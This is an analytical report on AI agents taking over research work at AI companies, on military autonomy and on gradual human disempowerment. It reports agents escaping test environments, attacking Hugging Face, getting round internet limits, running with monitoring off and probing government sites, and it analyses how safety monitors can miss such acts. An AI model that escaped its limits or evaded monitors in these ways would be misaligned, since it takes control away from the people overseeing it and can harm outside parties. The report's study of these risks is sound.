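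Agents also succeed more often. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October they finished 46% of such tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, where the hours are how long a person would take. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may come from choosing tasks better. It also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report had needed a person to step in at least once.

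Agents seem to do best when people have already defined success. An Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one scored each method by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision it closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% with 800 hours of running time and $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

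Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test without such a score, giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge a machine's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits reports from OpenAI's staff that agents write code quickly but have poor judgement about what an experiment shows.

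### Reading what the agents did

The researcher who started an agent checks its research results, and a safety team looks for agents that misbehave. The alarming numbers come from the safety teams.

Anthropic's automated monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50. The flagging rate implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read one flagged transcript in 2,000 and, at most, one transcript in a million overall. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same result, but their summary uses a looser figure, "less than 0.01%", because OpenAI's numbers imply that its monitors escalate between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions.

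Their summary goes too far in applying that figure to all "internal AI agent activity". The count leaves out researchers who read their own agents' work and treats every transcript alike. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and if they produced all those transcripts, the average one lasted only three to six minutes. Reading 50 transcripts that short would be even less scrutiny than it sounds, but leaving millions unread would also be less reckless.

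It may be acceptable for people to read only a tiny share of the agents' work if the automated monitors miss very little. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the monitors miss, and Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the summaries or the human step. Monitors can also fail together with the agents they watch. OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring switched off, and a monitor built on a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agent.

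Pistillo and colleagues' own example of an overwhelmed safety team is weaker. They suppose that an incident produces 5,000 flags and that people can read 50 a week, so clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. But Anthropic's monitor already produces 20 times as many flags in an ordinary week as that incident would, and software discards almost all of them. Another 5,000 would cause a backlog only if most of them were serious enough to get through the filters.

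A fast response may matter more than the number of reviewers. In September an OpenAI agent got round limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. More reviewers might not have helped, because most of the delay came after that point.

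### Choosing the research

The summary and main text of Pistillo and colleagues' report describe the handover of decisions differently. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and the summary interprets this to mean that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment. But the main text describes decision-making as the least advanced part of Handoff, and says that people still set the broad directions and senior staff keep the decisions with serious consequences.

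The main text is better supported. When Claude leads a task, a person still corrects and approves the work. An agent could lead a test of some training data, designing and running it, without having any say in whether Anthropic releases the model. Anthropic rated more than 90% of its research work at or above the level where AI "collaborates", so about two thirds was at exactly that level, under close human direction. It found no area of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

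The rise to 26% still matters because a person who makes one high-level request no longer makes the small choices along the way. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, such choices did much to determine the final recommendations. An average can also hide a research project in which AI leads every step, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such projects separately.

OpenAI found in September that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. That is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, since approving an experiment takes one sentence and writing its code may take thousands of lines. In interviews, which are more informative, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, according to Infobae. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage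 of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred those of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, though, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

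Pistillo and colleagues say that AI companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027 or 2028. One of their two sources is OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but OpenAI describes a system that works "under human supervision", so Handoff would still be incomplete by Pistillo and colleagues' own definition. The other source is an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which gives his own forecast, not the company's plan.

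### How much faster the research goes

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

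The estimate is uncertain. The rate on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

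METR's estimate contradicts Anthropic's August statement less than it seems, because they rest on different comparisons. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made the research about 1.7 times as fast, which is still short of double, although the earlier period already included some help from AI.

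Still, Anthropic seems to have been slow to recognise the change. METR said the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but that they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

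When Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of research would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. By October, employees were reporting a twelvefold gain. METR considers such polls very weak evidence, but even a twelvefold gain is far below what Anthropic estimated was needed.

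### A model of the race

Faster research makes caution a bigger disadvantage, because a company that stops for a month falls further behind. The best-known model of this problem is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

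A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its score would then be just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Cutting corners pays when es is greater than Δ. The most caution the leader can afford is therefore:

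s = Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is larger than e

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level, s, of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, s rises to 0.5.

Extra teams make a close race more likely, because the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). Knowledge can also add danger. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. A team in the dark gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting a little safety, while a team that knows it is neck and neck with a rival can gain the whole prize. At full enmity, the equations give these average chances of disaster:

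| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% |

When μ is 2, skill varies more and counts for more than cutting corners, so two ignorant teams have no reason to take risks. The direction in which these percentages move matters, but they aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no safety at all is certain to cause a disaster.

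*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers copy whichever approach is more successful. A reckless developer works v times as fast as a careful one, but loses its gains with probability p. When the prize for finishing first is large, developers are better off all being careful if p exceeds 1 − 1/v, but caution spreads without a safety rule only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. A safety rule would help developers when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78% they would not need one, and below 33% it would leave them worse off, though the calculation ignores harm to anyone else.

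The two models differ in who a failure harms. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the first failure ruins everyone, so nobody learns from it. In Han and colleagues' model, a reckless developer can suffer a setback alone, and if setbacks are likely enough, developers do better by being cautious even without an agreement.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy is almost exactly the rule s = Δ/e, under which a company can be cautious only in proportion to its lead.

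OpenAI then paused some of its training although no rival had agreed to do the same, which the simple model doesn't predict. In July its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July and stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In September it announced a wider pause after further incidents, including agents probing US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

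These pauses are evidence against the idea that a company with close rivals can never risk stopping. They fit Han and colleagues' model better, because the failures were visible and OpenAI suffered much of the damage. They suggest that companies will stop after an embarrassing incident, but this is less reassuring about dangers that give no warning.

The pauses were also narrow. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities, and the company's researchers moved to other models. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

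Delegation kept growing throughout. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and about $2,400 a day in October. The September pause covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, so either it ended quickly or staff switched to agents it didn't cover. By 18 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

People inside AI companies have asked for a slower race. In July, 1,386 employees signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted by KSL. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

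The speed METR measured at Anthropic comes from the same months. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, so it kept going while OpenAI paused. Amodei's position isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think it would be a mistake to slow down alone, as Anthropic openly argues. But a company that merely wanted credit for caution would say the same thing. Only a verified slowdown by its rivals would show which of these describes Anthropic.

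On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures alone would slow research.

The events of 2026 show that competition weakened one company's promise to stop, but not how much of the delegation competition caused. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, and a company with no rivals would also want to shorten that wait. Competition probably has more effect on whether companies do so before their checks are ready.

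### Reporting Handoff

Pistillo and colleagues want a US body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard quickly. Companies would report to the government, to the public or to both, and independent assessors would check the figures. OpenAI also says that governments should require companies to report their progress towards AI that improves itself, and a California state agency has recommended compulsory reports on automation levels. The proposed measures would reveal different things to a competitor:

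| What a company would report | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws that monitors and people both miss | How safe its checks are |
| Time from an agent's action to a fix | How safe its checks are |
| Decisions reserved for people, and any breaches | How much control people keep |
| Share of flawed proposals that people override | How much control people keep |
| Automation level for each type of task | How capable its agents are |
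| Computing power that agents can spend without approval | Both |

Planted flaws have precedents in other fields. American airport security adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays to see who notices, and medical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate real performance, since people who suspect a test behave differently.

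Anthropic's case for secrecy is the most serious objection to disclosure. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's assessment by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. *Racing to the Precipice* lends this some support, since knowing how close a rival is can make a team less careful. But that argument concerns capability, and a company could publish how many planted flaws its reviewers miss without telling anyone how to train a better model. A report of careless checks might tempt rivals to be careless too, though it would also help regulators decide where to look.

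Voluntary reports have left out a lot. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence emerged in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. METR planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. Compulsory reports would still depend on companies classifying their own work, and would also miss agents that can hide from a monitor.

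### Slowing down together

Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone would mostly change who leads. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. That would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

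The hardest part of a pause is verifying it. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and that a company which secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have agreed to inspect one another's weapons, but building the institutions and trust took decades. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another and lose little if a partner cheats. Short pauses with inspectors already in place would meet both conditions better than one long halt, though a pause of a few weeks might achieve little.

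An agreement could also stop the wrong work. When OpenAI's researchers could no longer use some of their computing power for Astra, they moved most of it to other models in a week, so a limit on one class of model would barely reduce the total computing power in use. A ban on new public releases would miss the work that matters most here, because METR linked Anthropic's speed-up to models the company had not released. An agreement meant to slow Handoff would have to cover what companies do with their agents internally, and inspectors would need access to the records that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

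## How far have armed forces handed over decisions, and where do they stop?

AI companies that agreed to slow down would need to inspect one another's work. Inspection is harder for armed forces, because their rivals are enemies who hide what their weapons can do. So far, armed forces have handed over the most decisions where the target is a missile, or where a person would be too slow or out of radio contact.

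### Why commanders want machines to decide

The American strategist John Boyd argued that a fighter who observes, decides and acts faster than an opponent makes the opponent's decisions out of date. Armed forces are also short of staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes a US Army corps that used Maven, a system that combines battlefield data and helps to pick targets. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

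In Ukraine, the main reason for letting drones steer themselves is jamming. Most attack drones there need a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy tries to cut. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that drones that steer themselves hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for those a person flies all the way. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit takes fewer than two self-steering drones, compared with about seven flown by a person. These are rough wartime estimates, but even half the gain would matter to an army short of pilots.

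Armies still have a choice when radio links are jammed, however. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until the end of the flight. The cable adds weight and can snag or break.

### How speed takes time from both sides

Suppose two countries each have 20 minutes' warning of the other's missiles. Officers need 5 minutes to order a response, which leaves 15 to check whether the warning is real. Country A then builds missiles that arrive in 8 minutes. Country B now has only 3 minutes for checking, so it hands the checking to software and builds faster missiles too, which puts A in the same position. Both countries have lost the time in which an officer might notice a false alarm, without either gaining a lead.

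That time mattered in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm.

A country faces less of this pressure if its forces can survive a first strike. A government with missiles on submarines, for example, can wait until the enemy's weapons land before it fires back. The pressure to automate is greatest on the side whose weapons are easiest to destroy. Machine speed also causes problems on stock exchanges, but an exchange can pause trading for everyone, while no one can pause two opposing armies in the same way.

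### Guns, drones and target lists

For decades, navies have let ships' guns fire without an order for each shot. Once the crew of an American ship has switched its Phalanx gun to automatic, the gun can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The crew makes that choice beforehand because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, too fast for a person to usefully approve each shot. During the 1991 Gulf War, the USS Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode when it fired at radar decoys released by the battleship Missouri, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

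Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. With self-steering drones, a pilot typically picks a target on a screen, the software locks on, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone. The pilot still authorises the attack, but the software carries it out. If the link fails 500 metres out and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can call it off for the last 20 seconds, even if the people at the target surrender. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and it may be in the air for longer.

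A drone that chooses its own target would be a much bigger change. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets using sensors rather than human input. In the same statement, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International says there are growing reports that armed forces are already deploying them. There is little proof of this. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody this way. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Investigators could rarely settle such a dispute from the wreckage, because the difference lies in the software settings.

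In Gaza, Israel's army used software to propose targets, which people then approved. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer system had produced 100 in a day. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a sample check had found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

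At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

The army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Such a rule can exist even if a busy officer spends only 20 seconds on the examination, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer, and others may have taken longer. Timestamped approval records could show how long officers took, but the army has not published any.

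The officers also said that commanders had accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. People set that limit, so more accurate software would not have changed it.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

Staff officers now use language models too. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the 2026 war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested what such models do when they play a country's leader. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a later test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

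| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Eight invented countries, all run by the same model | Two nuclear powers, each run by a model |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Length | 14 turns | 21 games, about 16 turns each on average |
| Choices | 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack | A ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
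| Nuclear use | Rare | Tactical weapons in 95% of games |

All five models in Rivera and colleagues' study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and with no obvious cause. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the later training that makes chatbots follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most violent. It once gave world peace as its reason for a nuclear attack. This suggests that training affects how aggressive a model is, so the results are weak evidence about models that developers have trained differently since.

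Payne's models were newer and reasoned at length about their opponents, yet they used nuclear weapons much more often. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when it was losing. When one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 18% of the time. In 86% of the games, an accident made at least one action more severe than the model had intended, and the opponent could not know it was accidental.

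The 95% figure is not a forecast of what a government with an AI adviser would do. No people played the same game, so the rules may have pushed any player towards escalation. The models had no voters, allies or cities to lose, and may have treated the crisis as fiction. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a different war game, and found that the two groups broadly agreed but differed considerably in the individual actions they chose.

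Payne's more useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it knew the game would end on a fixed turn. A military staff that tested its AI adviser only in exercises without a deadline could misjudge how it would behave in a crisis. This is a concern even if the model only drafts the options, because of automation bias.

### The American rule

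The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version defines "appropriate". The directive does not require a human in the loop, so a commander could arguably comply by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then launching a weapon that finds its own targets.

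Senior Pentagon officials must review certain autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or officials had waived the review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum claims that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no example. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. That describes a human on the loop, so an update could satisfy the memorandum without requiring anyone to approve individual attacks.

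A September memo by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also makes delay harder to justify. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, and says legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules on using the weapons. Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

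A Senate version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But for planning other attacks, the bill uses the directive's undefined phrase about human judgment.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. Amodei said that today's AI was not reliable enough to choose and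 attack targets without people, but he did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and offered to help make the AI more reliable.

OpenAI made its own deal with the department within days. Its contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the contract rules out less than Anthropic's ban did.

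In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let him exclude Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it. Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, and the dissenting judge disagreed.

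The government has a reasonable argument about who should decide. A model that refused a request during an operation could lead to deaths, and voters can remove a president but not a software company's board. However, the department could have met that concern by buying from someone else. The designation also affects other companies that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so it discourages suppliers from setting any limits. The June memorandum goes further and orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on.

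Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. A department spokesperson says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said only that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to do, in comments on CNBC.

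### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not provide for inspections or cover the systems that warn of an attack. A president with a few minutes to respond would still formally make the decision, but software that sorted the warnings could largely determine what he believed was happening.

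Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to start a year of treaty negotiations. More than 100 states supported a treaty, but decisions under the convention require consensus. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian and the Associated Press, reports that Russia obstructed the talks and the United States opposed binding rules. The delegates agreed to keep working until 2028 but did not promise a binding result.

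### Do limits survive a rival who may ignore them?

A limit on autonomous weapons is hard to verify because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software. An army could change the setting the day after an inspection, so each side can suspect the other of cheating even when both are complying.

Landmines are a precedent, because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it without anyone deciding to attack that person. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did, and they stayed in for years. In 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five moved to leave, citing the Russian threat. The prospect of fighting Russia changed their position, although Russia had been outside the treaty all along.

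Human control over nuclear weapons will probably last longer, because a country gains little by giving it up. If software launched missiles after a false alarm, the country that had trusted it would suffer the retaliation, whatever its rival had promised.

Armies also have selfish reasons to limit autonomy in conventional weapons. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that hastily fielded autonomous weapons could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries, which might then close their bases to US forces. He added that an enemy could cause such an accident by manipulating the software. A commander who takes that warning seriously has a reason to keep people in control even if Russia or China does not.

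## Could step-by-step delegation cost people control of their institutions?

A government that replaces its soldiers with machines no longer has to fear that soldiers will refuse an order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people to run them. If AI systems did the work instead, people could lose their influence through many small replacements, each sensible for whoever made it, without any AI system seizing power.

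### The premises

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people use on purpose, by voting or boycotting a company, from the influence they have because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

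In its strongest form the argument has seven premises, and all but the last are empirical:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, consent and attention. (Empirical, about the past.)
2. AI systems will become better or cheaper than people at most of what institutions need. (Empirical, a forecast.)
3. Firms, governments and individuals will then replace people, because those who hold back fall behind. (Empirical, a forecast.)
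4. Institutions that need people less will serve them less, even if people keep their votes, property and legal rights. (Empirical, with partial precedents.)
5. When people lose influence over one institution, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others. (Empirical, with partial precedents.)
6. People will not stop or reverse the process while they still can. (Empirical, a forecast.)
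7. Losing this influence for good would be a catastrophe, even for people who stayed rich. (A value judgement.)

Premise 1 has good support. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make those things. They also cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to give their people more say in return.

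Premise 2 is much more speculative. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave them little other work to move to. On premise 3, Hendrycks expects competition to force firms to keep delegating, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless firms to lose out to competitors.

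The conclusion needs all of these premises, so it can be doubtful even if each looks likely. Someone who treated premises 2 to 6 as independent and gave each an 80% chance would give all five together a 33% chance. But the premises aren't independent. If AI became much better than people at most work, for example, the pressure to replace people would also be stronger, so the combined chance could be considerably higher than 33%.

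### Losing influence while getting richer

Suppose household spending accounts for 70% of an economy's output. AI then makes the economy 20 times as large, mostly by building factories, power stations and data centres for firms that AI systems run, while household spending doubles. People are now twice as rich, but their spending accounts for only 7% of output, and most of the economy no longer produces things for them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

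People's loss of control would become absolute if they could no longer meet their basic needs. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land and electricity fivefold, households whose income had doubled could buy only 40% as much land and electricity as before, even though films and medical advice might cost almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful beliefs have needed living believers, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas could keep such a belief going without human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines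 of prompting. The example is weak because people spread Sydney themselves and AI companies now adjust their products to suppress it.

Premise 5 is why Kulveit and colleagues don't expect governments to fix the problem. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but it would then depend less on its citizens, and they would depend more on it. They could put less pressure on it by refusing to work or pay taxes, and they would have more to lose from opposing it. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

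The tobacco case also offers some hope, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned advertisements for them. But these changes came slowly, after enormous harm, and while governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers. The case doesn't show how well people could correct such problems without that leverage.

### Does any AI system have to be misaligned?

Two earlier accounts of a gradual loss of control differ from this one over whether AI systems have to pursue the wrong goals. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with goals that are easy to measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. An AI system that learns by trial and error to lower the number will use whatever works. At first people notice and choose a better measure. Later the system becomes too complicated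 for them to fix, and they may never agree on when things went wrong.

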